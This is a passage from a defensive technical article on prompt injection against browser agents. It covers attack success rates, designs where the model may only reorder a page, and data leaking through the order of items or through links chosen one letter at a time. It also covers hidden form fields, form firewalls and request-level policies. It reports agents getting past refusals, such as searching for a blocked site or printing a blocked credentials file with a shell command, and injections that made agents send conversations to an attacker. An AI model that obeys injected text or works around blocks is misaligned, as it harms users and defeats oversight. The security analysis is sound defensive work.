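| Sonnet 5, Shade | 200 per scenario | 7 of 40 scenarios | 5 of 40 scenarios |

Among rival companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash best resisted the competition attacks, which had a 9.2% success rate against it after 15 attempts. The rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%. For Fable 5.1, it was 4.1% on computer use, the task most like web browsing, and close to zero on the other tasks. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade much better than Fable 5.1 did, despite being less capable, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant.

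The lowest published attack success rate for browser agents is zero, which The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. With so few scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2%. Measured rates also depend on the choice of attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, but the September system card gives 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. For that card's browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks first generated against Opus 4.7, so the tests don't show what an attacker could do by working directly on a newer model.

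### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 attempts, this is about 63% if *p* is 1% and about 10% if *p* is 0.1%.

Here *n* is the number of attacks an agent reads, not the number of pages. Known injections are rare enough that most users would take a long time to encounter a hundred. But an attacker may not care which user falls victim. If 1,000 agents read the same injected review and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about ten successes.

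False alarms add up in the same way. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages has a 39% chance of interrupting a task that involves reading 50 of them.

Treating attempts as independent is often a poor assumption. With detectors on, 2.05% of Shade's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only 18. Some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so the average rate overstates the chance of breaking a given scenario in 200 attempts. The formula also overestimates the success of repeated attacks on Opus 4.6. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 79% by the eighth attempt, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200.

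The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on each new attempt. WARD always returns the same verdict for the same input, so a review that gets past it once will get past every copy of WARD given the same page and task. The 1,000 agents might then all be exposed, or none of them.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Supporters of these methods argue that imperfect security can still be useful. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are worth having because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But detectors may add little work for a determined attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which is still very few for an automated attacker.

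Developers can also combine defences. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks incoming text with detectors and blocks dangerous actions with a classifier, including when it controls a browser. An attack would have to get past both. The combination is much stronger than either layer alone only if the two fail on different attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined.

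Filters only partly cover outcome manipulation. In one test of WARD, a user wanted ten used city bikes in Berlin for under €200 from the classified-ads site Kleinanzeigen. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box with ten invented listings, in exactly the format the user had asked for. The box contained no obvious command and looked like a normal feature of the site. WARD classified the page as harmless. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter detector would probably catch more attacks of this kind, but would also flag more of the genuine recommendations on websites.

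## What can go wrong if the model may only reorder a page?

A model can still be useful after losing most of its capabilities. One of the narrowest designs lets the model only reorder what is already on a page. For example, a shopper who wants headphones for long flights could have a browser extension ask a model to sort the shop's listings by how comfortable reviewers found them. The shopper would then read the sorted page and buy the headphones without the model.

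Nobody seems to have published a test of a browser agent with exactly this limit, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning from its rules and from how browsers work. The exception is ranking, because search systems already use language models to sort results and researchers have attacked them directly.

### A validator in a few lines

Code picks one list on the page, such as the search results, and numbers its *k* items. The model receives the numbered text of the items and the user's request, and replies with the numbers in a new order. It has no tools and no other output. Code then checks the reply and moves the items:

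```
items = the k entries of one list, numbered before the model reads them
reply = the model's output

if reply is not a plain list of whole numbers: stop
if sorted(reply) is not [1, 2, ..., k]: stop
if the page has changed the list in the meantime: stop

for n in reply:
    move items[n] to the end of the list
```

The second check catches missing, repeated and invented numbers. The third check matters because a page can add or remove listings while the model is working. The loop moves each item to the end of the list in turn, so the list ends up in the order given in the reply.

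For the worst-case test, suppose a hostile reviewer chooses the model's reply. With ten listings, the reviewer can pick one of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, or send something invalid, which leaves the page as it was. The code only moves existing nodes, so no reply can add a sentence or a link. The code also has no step for typing, clicking, opening an address or submitting a form, so the reviewer can't replace the user's email address, order the $2,000 pair or post the card details in a public answer. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) likewise recommends placing safety limits in the code that carries out actions.

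Small improvements can easily break the guarantee. A developer might want the model to add a line explaining its top choice, but the reviewer could then use that line to send the user a message. Letting the model drop irrelevant items would let the reviewer hide a rival's product. If the model could choose which list to sort, it could pick one where order matters more than it does in search results.

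### Putting the attacker's item first

A dishonest seller may want only a better position on the page. The design does not prevent this attack, known as outcome manipulation, because the validator accepts any ordering, including one that puts the seller's product first.

In search research, a listwise ranker is a model that receives a numbered list of texts and returns the numbers in order of relevance. A model that may only reorder a page produces the same kind of output, so attacks on listwise rankers show what a hostile listing could achieve. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models rank four passages for a search query, then added an instruction to a passage that had not come first and ran the model again. The instruction that worked best on lists kept the ranking task but redefined relevance to favour the passage containing it. With GPT-4.1-mini, that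 passage came first in 99.9% of lists.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment and got much the same result. They also measured how such attacks affect a longer ranking. A keyword search supplied 100 passages for each query, and every irrelevant passage carried an injection. Code then built the ranking by repeatedly asking the model to pick the best of four passages. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results and equals 1 when the most relevant passages come first.

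| Model | Attacked passage ranked first of four | Quality without attack | Quality under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Flan-T5-XL | no valid lists | 0.69 | 0.69 |

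The keyword search alone scored 0.51, so reordering by the attacked models made the results far worse. An injection in every irrelevant passage is an extreme case, but the attack in the first column needs only one hostile text. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, probably because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Short texts were also more vulnerable. Among the specialised collections, attacks worked best on the one whose documents averaged 50 words, closer to the length of a product listing than an article.

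Flan-T5-XL is an older type of model that reads its whole input in both directions before it writes. It chose the attacked passage in only about 3% of comparisons. But it never produced a list in the required format, so the validator would reject all its replies, and a developer would have to ask it for one best item at a time. It was also tested against only two fixed attacks, neither designed to target it. Neither study tested current frontier models as rankers, though these models resist injected instructions much better on other tasks.

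In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a shop page. They had Qwen3-8B sort product descriptions from Amazon searches, ten at a time, and added text to promote the product that normally came last. A plain instruction to the model lifted that product from tenth place to about fourth on average. Text that another language model had refined over several rounds did nearly as well. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to choose the text only moved the product to around ninth.

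Many of the plain instructions failed when the product first had to get through the shop's search. The added text diluted the description and made it match the query less well, so the product stayed in the top ten results in only 59% of cases. With the refined attacks, it stayed there in 87 to 99% of cases. The shop's search also helps protect a browser extension that sorts search results, because the model never sees a listing that drops out of them. Instructions placed in a review may avoid this obstacle if the search ignores reviews.

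*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a product recommender and points out that a seller who could use an injected instruction to move a product into first place could get a similar boost from a well-written fake review. That is a fair point, but a single instruction takes less work than a dozen plausible reviews, and if the ranker reads all the listings together, one review can also push every rival down. The paper's recommender handles each review in a separate model call, which confines a hostile review to its own product.

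Code can also limit the damage without judging any text. It can remove listings over $200 before the model sees them, so that no reordering can put the $2,000 pair in front of the shopper. It can reject any reordering that moves an item more than three places, though this would also stop a good product that the shop had placed far down the page from reaching the top. And it can let the shopper return to the shop's original order with one click.

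### Genuine words in a misleading place

A page's meaning depends partly on which items appear next to each other. Suppose the shop's developers made the name, price and warning of each product separate entries in one long list. The model could then place "$150" under the $2,000 headphones, and the user would click "buy" believing they cost $150, even though every word on the page was genuine. The checkout might show the real price, but a misplaced warning about a battery recall could go unnoticed.

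Reordering a conversation is more dangerous than reordering a shop's page. Suppose one person in a forum thread asks whether vinegar is safe on a steel sink, another asks whether it is safe to mix with bleach, and someone answers the first question with "Yes, I do it all the time." If the model moves that answer beneath the second question, the page gives advice that could injure a reader. Reordering the steps in a recipe or repair instructions can also be harmful.

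The rule that no reply can create text has a small exception. In a numbered list, the browser generates each entry's number from its position. If a magazine publishes its ten best headphones as such a list, moving the attacker's product to the top gives it the number 1 under the magazine's name. Style rules can have a similar effect, for instance by putting a "top pick" badge on whichever entry comes first.

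Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a related problem in a chatbot for medicine leaflets. The model only selects passages, which code then displays, so all the text shown comes from the leaflet. But a hostile prompt could make the model skip the passage about when the medicine is unsafe. A model that can only reorder a page can't delete a warning, but it could move the warning to the bottom of a long page, which may have nearly the same effect.

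Some of these mistakes can happen without an attacker. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution* (2026) studied models that edited the DOM to fix slow pages. The models could identify what individual elements were for, but often failed to predict how their changes would affect the layout. A model that is given only numbered text has even less information for predicting this.

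The best remedy is to move whole units. If a product card holds its name, price, warning and button in one element, it can go anywhere in the list without those details appearing to belong to another product. Code should leave threads, instructions and published rankings alone, because reordering them would change their meaning. Moving only whole units restricts the design, since websites build their lists in many ways and code will sometimes misidentify a complete card on an unfamiliar site. A tool made for a few known shops can use hand-written rules for each one.

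### How much information an order can carry

The order of the items can also encode a message. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so one order can carry up to log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits. An attacker could therefore assign a different order to each of the million possible six-digit login codes. Nineteen items are enough to encode any 16-digit card number. Forty items, a common size in the Amazon search data that Yin and colleagues used, can carry about 159 bits, or nearly 20 bytes.

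The leak requires that the model have the secret in its context, perhaps because the same assistant has just read the user's email, and that the attacker be able to see the new order. Scripts in the page can see it, whether they belong to the shop or to a third party whose code the shop loads, but a reviewer who can only post text cannot. Other observers may learn a little. For example, if a seller hosts the photo for a listing and the browser loads photos only as they come into view, the seller can tell from the request for the photo that the listing has moved up.

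A model might struggle to encode a six-digit login code as one of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten items, but in the worst-case test the attacker fully controls the reply, and there are also easier schemes. If the extension sorts the list again each time the page refreshes it, the model could reveal one digit per refresh by choosing which of the ten items comes first. The whole code would take six refreshes.

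Restricting the set of orders reduces the capacity per sort:

| Orders allowed for ten items | Number of orders | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| Choose the top three, leave the rest as they were | 720 | 9.5 bits |
| Move no item more than one place | 89 | 6.5 bits |
| Choose one item for the top | 10 | 3.3 bits |

These limits slow a leak but don't stop it unless the extension also limits how often it sorts. The third option prevents the attacker from taking first place but makes the sorting almost useless, while the last option still lets the attacker take first place.

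Keeping private data out of the model's context works better. If the model sees only the page and a general request, the order can reveal only those. This requires a fresh model call with no history, mailbox or saved profile. It also requires removing third-party frames and account details from the page the model sees, because the browser normally hides some of that text from the scripts that read the order, and the order could reveal it to them.

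If the user's request is private, reordering the page leaks something about it even when nobody attacks. When someone asks for headphones that work with hearing aids, those products move to the top, and the shop's scripts can infer what the user asked for. To prevent this, the extension can leave the page unchanged and show the sorted list in its own panel, which page scripts cannot read. The panel should load all the photos at once and in a fixed sequence, because fetching them in ranked order would reveal the ranking to the servers that host them. The panel is somewhat less convenient for the user, and the shop still learns which product the user opens, as it would without the extension.

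### What the browser does when nodes move

Browsers also use the order of nodes to decide how a page behaves. WHATWG, a group of browser makers, maintains these rules in the HTML Standard.

Forms are the most sensitive to reordering. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure* defines a form's default button as its first submit button in tree order. If a browser lets users submit a form by pressing Enter in a text field, it must click that button when they do. Suppose an account form has a "Save" button followed by "Delete account". If the model swaps them, a user who corrects a spelling and presses Enter deletes the account, even though the model clicked nothing and the validator worked as designed.

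When a browser submits a form, it also sends the fields in the order they appear in the document tree. A shopping basket may have several fields named "quantity", which the shop's server matches to products by position. If the model sorts the basket, someone who wanted one pair of headphones and three cables could end up ordering three pairs of headphones and one cable.

A form control normally belongs to the nearest form that encloses it, so moving it into another form changes where its contents go. For example, a delivery address could be submitted with a newsletter sign-up and sent to a different company. A control can also be linked to a form by ID, in which case the browser uses the first element in the tree with that ID. If two forms share an ID, swapping them can change which one a button submits. Autofill also depends on position, since browsers may treat a text field followed by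 a password field as the username, the first password field after it as the current password, and the next as the new password.

Frames cause a different problem. Chrome for Developers' *Preserve state during DOM mutations with moveBefore()* explains that a script that moves a node in the usual way removes it and inserts it again. WHATWG's *The iframe element* requires the browser to destroy the page inside a frame on removal and create a new one on insertion, so moving a frame reloads it. A user who was typing card details into a payment frame would lose them. The reload also sends a new request to the frame's server, so reordering can cause network traffic after all, though the page determines the address and the model can't add anything to it. The loop in the validator reinserts every item whatever the model replies, so the reload shows only that a sort took place. A faster version that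 moved only misplaced items would also let an advertiser detect whether its item had moved.

Since version 133, released in February 2025, Chrome has also offered moveBefore(), which moves a node without removing it. This preserves the contents of frames, the keyboard focus and open dialogs, among other things, according to MDN's *Document* page on the method. But moveBefore() doesn't solve the form problems, because the tree still ends up in a new order.

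Tab order normally follows the source order, as web.dev's *Focus* notes, so when nodes are moved, people who navigate by keyboard reach the items in the new order. A developer could avoid most side effects of moving nodes by changing only their visual order with a style rule, but then the Tab key would jump around the screen, which web.dev warns against.

A user can also click the wrong "buy" button if the extension reorders the list just as they click. To prevent this, the extension should sort only when the user asks and ignore clicks on the list for a moment afterwards.

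A few stricter rules remove most of these problems:

- Code chooses the list, and items stay inside the same parent element, so that nothing can move from one form to another.
- The list must not be inside a form. A product card may contain its own small form, as long as all the form's controls are inside the card and its identifiers are unique on the page.
- Each item must be a complete unit that makes sense anywhere in the list.
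- Items with frames stay where they are, or code moves them with moveBefore().
- Code saves the original order and gives the user a button to restore it.

The second rule excludes the basket and the account form, where sorting has little value anyway. None of the rules depends on the model behaving correctly, so they pass the worst-case test, as the validator does. They don't cover site scripts that react when an element is moved. A site that used such a script to trigger a hidden purchase would already be hostile, but a badly written page might break.

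### Less freedom and more freedom

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' general principle for safe agents is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Reordering a list of product cards comes close to satisfying this principle but reordering an account form clearly doesn't, so a developer can't judge reordering in general and has to check what the order of elements affects on the pages in question.

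Their action-selector pattern gives the model even less freedom. The model reads only the user's request and translates it into one of a few predefined actions. It never sees what the action returns. On the shop page, the actions might be to sort by price, to sort by star rating or to show only wireless headphones, and ordinary code would carry them out. A hostile review can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. With eight possible actions, the resulting order can reveal at most three bits about the request.

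The model can't use what it doesn't read, so it could not sort headphones by comfort on long flights unless the shop already had a score for that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly conclude that the action-selector pattern gives up most of the benefit of a language model in an assistant that searches a user's files. A seller can also still buy fake five-star ratings. For requests that a price or a rating can settle, though, the action selector is the better choice, because it is just as useful and instructions injected into a review can't reach the model.

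*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an accessibility agent with much more freedom. It is a Chrome extension that sends a page's style rules to a small model on the user's computer, asks for new ones that make the page easier to read, and adds any valid rules the model returns. Wanscher and colleagues tried six models on 20 websites, half of them known for good accessibility, and counted violations of 18 criteria before and after. One model never produced a usable reply. Across the other five models' 100 trials, the page improved in 24 and got worse in 20. On the sites that were already accessible, 14 trials helped and 14 did harm. No attacker was involved. The models could not see the rendered page, so they had to guess which colours would overlap.

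Wanscher and colleagues conclude that an agent must treat a model's output as untrusted input. They built a loop that applies the new rules, recounts the violations and keeps the change only if there are fewer of them and none is of a new type. Otherwise it restores the page and tries again, up to three times. The loop rejected all 126 harmful style sheets from a program written to produce them, and it repaired all 30 faulty test pages when another program supplied correct fixes. The researchers have not yet reported results with real models.

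As a defence against injection, this loop is weaker than the permutation check. Style rules can hide a warning, lay one element over another, insert text or fetch an image from any server. The loop counts accessibility violations, so a style sheet that fixed the contrast and also contacted an attacker's server would pass. A reviewer couldn't easily exploit this, since the model reads style rules and not reviews, but a third party that supplies some of the page's styles could try. The permutation check has no such gap because it accepts only replies from a set small enough to analyse in advance, rather than looking for signs of harm.

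One advantage of the accessibility agent is that removing its style sheet restores the original page exactly, whereas putting nodes back in their old order does not restore what a user had typed into a frame that reloaded.

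## How is form submission put out of the agent's reach?

Most web agents need to do more than reorder a list. An agent that compares train fares has to click and type, and clicks and keystrokes can also submit a form. Sites use forms to take orders, change account settings and publish messages, so a designer may want an agent that can do everything on a page except submit forms.

### Telling, refusing and removing

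The easiest way to prevent submission is to tell the model not to submit. Tabstack, a Mozilla service that runs web agents for other programs, accepts such an instruction as a "guardrail", a plain-language description of what the agent should avoid. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* notes that the guardrail is optional and off by default. In the worst-case test, the attacker chooses the model's output, so the instruction has no effect.

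Code in the harness can instead refuse the request. In *Building Browser Agents*, the code looks up the label of the element the model tries to click. It blocks the click if the label contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password", unless the user has confirmed the action. The model can't override this check, but the check works only if it recognises every dangerous click. "Place order" contains none of those four words, nor does a delete button labelled in German, and on a hostile page the attacker writes the labels. If the model clicks by screen coordinates, the code has no label to look up.

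Some agents cannot submit anything. The same paper describes assistants that only summarise pages or guide a user through them, with no tool for clicking, typing or opening a tab. The reorder-only design is also in this group. These agents pass the worst-case test for submission because the harness contains no code that could submit anything, but the user has to do all the clicking.

Refusals are also weak because developers build agents to get round obstacles. The system prompt in *Building Browser Agents* tells the model never to repeat a failed action and to try a different tool or sequence. Tabstack's engine, Pilo, also feeds each error back to the model so that it can try something else (Tabstack, *Scaling Web Automation with Pilo and Agentic AI*). An agent may therefore look for a way past a refusal even when nobody is attacking it. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found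 that stopping an agent from opening Hacker News directly was not enough, because it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar case in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The tool refused to open a file of credentials, so the model printed the file with a shell command.

### Six routes to a submission

An agent can submit a form without clicking the submit button. Pressing Enter in a text field usually submits it, and *Building Browser Agents* describes key presses as the usual fallback when a click fails. Some typing tools have an option to press Enter after the text, and a line break at the end of the text can have the same effect. If the harness lets the model send several actions in one batch, the code has to check each of them.

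| Route | Tool list | Element check | Network request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a submit button | Remove clicking | Refuse clicks on submit buttons | Block the form's request |
| Pressing Enter in a field | Remove the Enter key | Refuse Enter inside a form | Block the form's request |
| Typing with a submit option | Remove the option and strip line breaks | Refuse the option inside a form | Block the form's request |
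| Running a script | Remove the tool | Nothing to check | Block the script's request |
| Opening an address that changes something | Allow only approved addresses | Check where a link leads | Block known dangerous addresses |
| Page script that reacts to a click or change | Remove clicking, typing and selecting | Unreliable | Block requests the task doesn't need |

A button inside a form submits it unless the site's developer specifies otherwise, so an element check should look at the button's type as well as its label. A tool that runs scripts bypasses element checks, because a script can send data without interacting with any element. Few shopping tasks need such a tool, so a designer can leave it out.

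Addresses are harder to control. When a browser opens an address, it sends a GET request, which by convention only fetches something, while POST requests make changes. Some sites break this convention, such as with a link that cancels a subscription when opened. An address can also carry stolen data. Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude chat product by letting the fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned.

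That rule had an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched, and the security researcher Ayush Paul exploited it. As Willison recounts, Paul used his site to tell the model that it had to identify its user by following links one letter at a time. His server recorded which links the model opened, which gave him the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among 26 links can reveal up to log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, so an agent can leak data just by choosing between addresses that the attacker wrote in advance. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

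Page scripts are the hardest submission route to block. Many sites use them to save a setting as soon as someone flips a switch, with no submit button. An element check can't distinguish that switch from any other checkbox, and it can't determine in general what a script will do when the switch changes. The designer has to remove the tool that lets the agent flip the switch or inspect the request that the script sends.

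A logged-out browser profile helps with all six routes. The requests still go out, but without the user's login, so the server doesn't connect them to the user's account. On the shop page, a malicious reviewer could still make the agent press the buy button, but there would be no saved card to charge and no email address to change. Logging out doesn't help against links that work without a login, such as the download links Microsoft's OneDrive can create, which give the file to anyone who has them. It also doesn't protect information the user has typed into the conversation.

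### Typed data can leave before submission

A script on a page can read a field every time its contents change. Shops use this to suggest products while a customer is still typing, so the unfinished query has already reached the shop's server. A hostile page can do the same with any field. If the harness blocks every submission but lets the agent type a home address, the page's owner can still get the address. To protect the address, the harness must keep the agent from typing it or block the page's own requests.

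Agents can also fill in form fields that the user cannot see. *AI, Fill This Form*, by dos Santos, Terada and colleagues, describes an attack called Ghost Field Exfiltration that requires no prompt injection. A hostile page shows a form with a single box for an email address, but it also contains fields for other data that the attacker has shrunk to nothing, made almost transparent or placed behind something else. The user gives the agent some personal data and asks it to fill in the page. The agent reads the DOM, which includes the hidden fields, and fills them in along with the visible one. A detector that looks for instructions in the page finds none, because the attack relies on the user's own request.

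dos Santos and colleagues built 100 such pages, covering themes such as finance and job applications, and tried each with three models in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. They ran the extension in a mode that acts without asking for permission. The table shows how often the agent filled in and submitted everything the attacker wanted. Each percentage for one type of data comes from 20 runs.

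| Data requested by hidden fields | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 40% | 45% | 80% |
| Professional details | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Personal identification | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Infrastructure secrets | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Cryptocurrency assets | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All types together | 19% | 27% | 64% |

The two larger models never leaked all of a developer's or cryptocurrency owner's secrets, but they often leaked personal details. dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models were recognising sensitive types of data rather than the trick itself. When the user pasted the data into the chat, Sonnet leaked everything in 45% of runs and Opus in 39%, compared with under 12% when the agent had to fetch the data from a PDF or a web address. A model may treat pasted data as permission to enter it anywhere. The tests covered one company's extension and models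 that Anthropic has since replaced, so the rates may be lower today.

The researchers suggest a check before submission that flags fields missing from the visible page. In their tests the agent submitted the form itself, so this check would have run in time. But a script on the page could have copied each field as the agent filled it in, so the harness should check that a field is visible before typing in it. Code could also remove invisible fields from what the model reads. This code would need to handle all five hiding methods in the study. Two of these, fields meant only for screen readers and fields underneath other elements, are left in place by PixieBrix's hidden-text filter.

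### Mozilla's form firewall

Mozilla chose to restrict both typing and submission after an attack on Tabstack. In May 2026 Brave, which makes a rival browser, asked Tabstack to summarise a page that contained invisible instructions. The agent opened a form on another site, typed the conversation so far into it and submitted it to Brave's server, and never wrote the summary. Mozilla confirmed the problem the next day and released a new version of Pilo on June 1.

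Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes the main change as a firewall between the model's decisions and the browser. For each action on a form, the code checks the type of field, where the value came from and whether a person has approved it. The agent may use controls such as search boxes, date pickers and sliders. It may not fill in free-text or sensitive fields by itself, or submit a form containing data that it entered without approval. Even a search may go only to the host that served the current page, and if the code can't identify that host, it blocks the submission. The program that calls Tabstack can list trusted hosts or switch the firewall off.

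When the firewall blocks an action, Pilo's command-line program prints advice for the user on how to proceed. The model never sees this advice, so an injected instruction can't make the model use it to persuade the user to turn the firewall off. Mozilla also put marks around web content and told the model to distrust what was inside them. This is a form of spotlighting, which a model can disregard, although Mozilla calls the boundary structural because code adds the marks.

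The firewall would have stopped Brave's attack, since the conversation went into a free-text field, and Brave confirmed that the fix worked. Neither company reports any attack designed against the new rules, and the rules as published seem to leave some gaps. Mozilla writes that an attacker could call a field a search box but still couldn't make the agent submit it to the attacker's domain. That is true of a form on an honest site that sends its data elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to hold if the agent is already on the attacker's site, where the same-host rule permits the submission. A script there could also read the search box before the agent submits it. Mozilla describes no limit on the addresses that the agent may open, so an attacker might instead get it to open an address that contains the data. Because Pilo treats a starting address from the caller as consent to interact with that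 site, an attacker whose own page is the starting point might not need another site.

### Checking the request instead of the click

Checking a page element means guessing what a click on it will do. Meng and colleagues instead check the requests the browser sends. Clicking "buy", pressing Enter and running a page script may all lead to the same request to the shop's server, so one rule about that request covers all three. Their system, CELLMATE, is a Chrome extension that works with any agent and applies such rules in four steps.

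1. The website's developer, or a trusted third party, writes a site map that gives requests a meaning. On Amazon, for example, a GET request to the cart's address means "view cart", and a POST request to a certain checkout address means "place order".
2. The same people write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the websites it involves and the smallest set of policies that will suffice. This model sees only the task and the policies, so an injected review can't influence it. The user confirms the choice, which then stays fixed.
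4. The extension intercepts each request from the agent's browser session, looks it up and lets it through or blocks it.

For the headphones task, the policies might let the agent view products, change the cart and place one order of up to $200. A hostile reviewer could still make the agent click anything on the page, but the extension would block requests to change the user's email address, place the $2,000 order or post the public reply containing the card details. CELLMATE can also count requests, because a price cap of $50 alone would let an agent check out two carts at $49 each.

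Meng and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 choose policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models chose exactly the right set for 94 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Accuracy fell to 81 to 97% on retail tasks that also required a value such as a price limit. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and granted permission to add items to the cart. If the model leaves out a necessary permission, the task fails, while an unnecessary permission gives an attacker another action to exploit.

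The CELLMATE paper tests the blocking on the code-hosting site GitLab with 12 attacker goals from WASP, such as creating an access token. Scripts carried out the attacker's steps directly, which simulates the worst case, where the agent has already been fooled. The active policies allowed only what was needed to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, though every goal required an action that the policies forbade.

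CELLMATE added little delay. A series of 11 page loads took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a site map of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300, an increase of 7 to 15%. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so a user would hardly notice. The larger burden is writing a site map for every website and updating it whenever the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries. They argue that developers already maintain similar files, such as the ones that tell search engines what to index. Actions missing from a map have no more protection than they do today.

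CELLMATE also can't check some traffic sent over WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites keep open for live updates, because the messages often use private formats it can't interpret. The price cap can fail too, because the extension reads the total from the page. An agent could exceed the cap by checking out before the page updates the total, so the prototype slows down rapid actions. A third-party script that the shop has loaded into its page might also be able to change the total.

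CELLMATE's biggest gap is that it doesn't track why the agent sends a request. If a task requires commenting on a GitLab issue, the extension allows the comment whether it contains "we are working on it" or a secret that an injection told the agent to copy. The researchers left out WASP's forum attacks for this reason, since posting a comment there is legitimate and only its content does harm.

Coarser network rules, which allow or block whole domains, leave even more room. Willison describes three cases in which data left through a permitted domain:

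- Salesforce let its AI agent's interface load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received data about sales leads.
- Antigravity's browser had a default list that included webhook.site, where anyone can record incoming requests.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could reach Anthropic's own servers. Attackers could supply their own account key, have the agent upload the user's files and collect them from that account.

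### Choosing which power to remove

A designer can't put every power out of an agent's reach and still have a useful agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, and that removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison considers external communication the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outbound requests.

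Removing form submission completely is difficult, because any web request, image or link can carry data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. But a message could contain an image from an attacker's server, with stolen data in the image's address, and opening the message sent the data to that server.

The trifecta also covers only theft. An attacker who wants to delete a project or order the wrong headphones doesn't need to receive anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property. Under this rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these in one session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example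 by a person who approves its actions. The rule is modelled on one from 2019 that tells Chromium browser programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta's example of a browsing agent is a research assistant that may open any address and fill in forms. It runs in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins and has little private information beyond the user's request. An injection can still make the agent submit a form, but the agent has little private information to put in it and isn't logged in to any account it could act on.

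Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's diagram had labelled that combination "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a designer now has to know in advance which systems matter. A public contact form needs no login, yet an agent could use it to send an abusive message in the user's name.

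The rule doesn't specify which power the shopping agent should lose. The agent has to read reviews to compare headphones, and it needs the saved card and the power to place an order to buy a pair, so Meta would require supervision. A designer could instead split the task between a logged-out agent that reads the reviews and a second agent, in a separate session, that buys the chosen product without reading any. The reviewer then couldn't reach the card or the account settings, but could still influence which product is chosen. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent milder harms such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

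Another objection is that these rules give up too much if models and classifiers can now stop injections by themselves. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code in July 2026 with 72 injection scenarios that the company had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, and one Anthropic employee suggested the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". But each model faced at most ten attempts per scenario, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker. Willison wants more independent evidence and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary setup steps. Willison would rather run agents where they have no data or tools that could do harm.

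## Can each page element be limited to its own powers?

An agent buying headphones needs to click the buy button but not the account settings. Blocking all of the agent's clicks would prevent both. Two research systems from 2026, Prismata and INTACT, instead set limits for each page element.

### Why "click" has no fixed meaning

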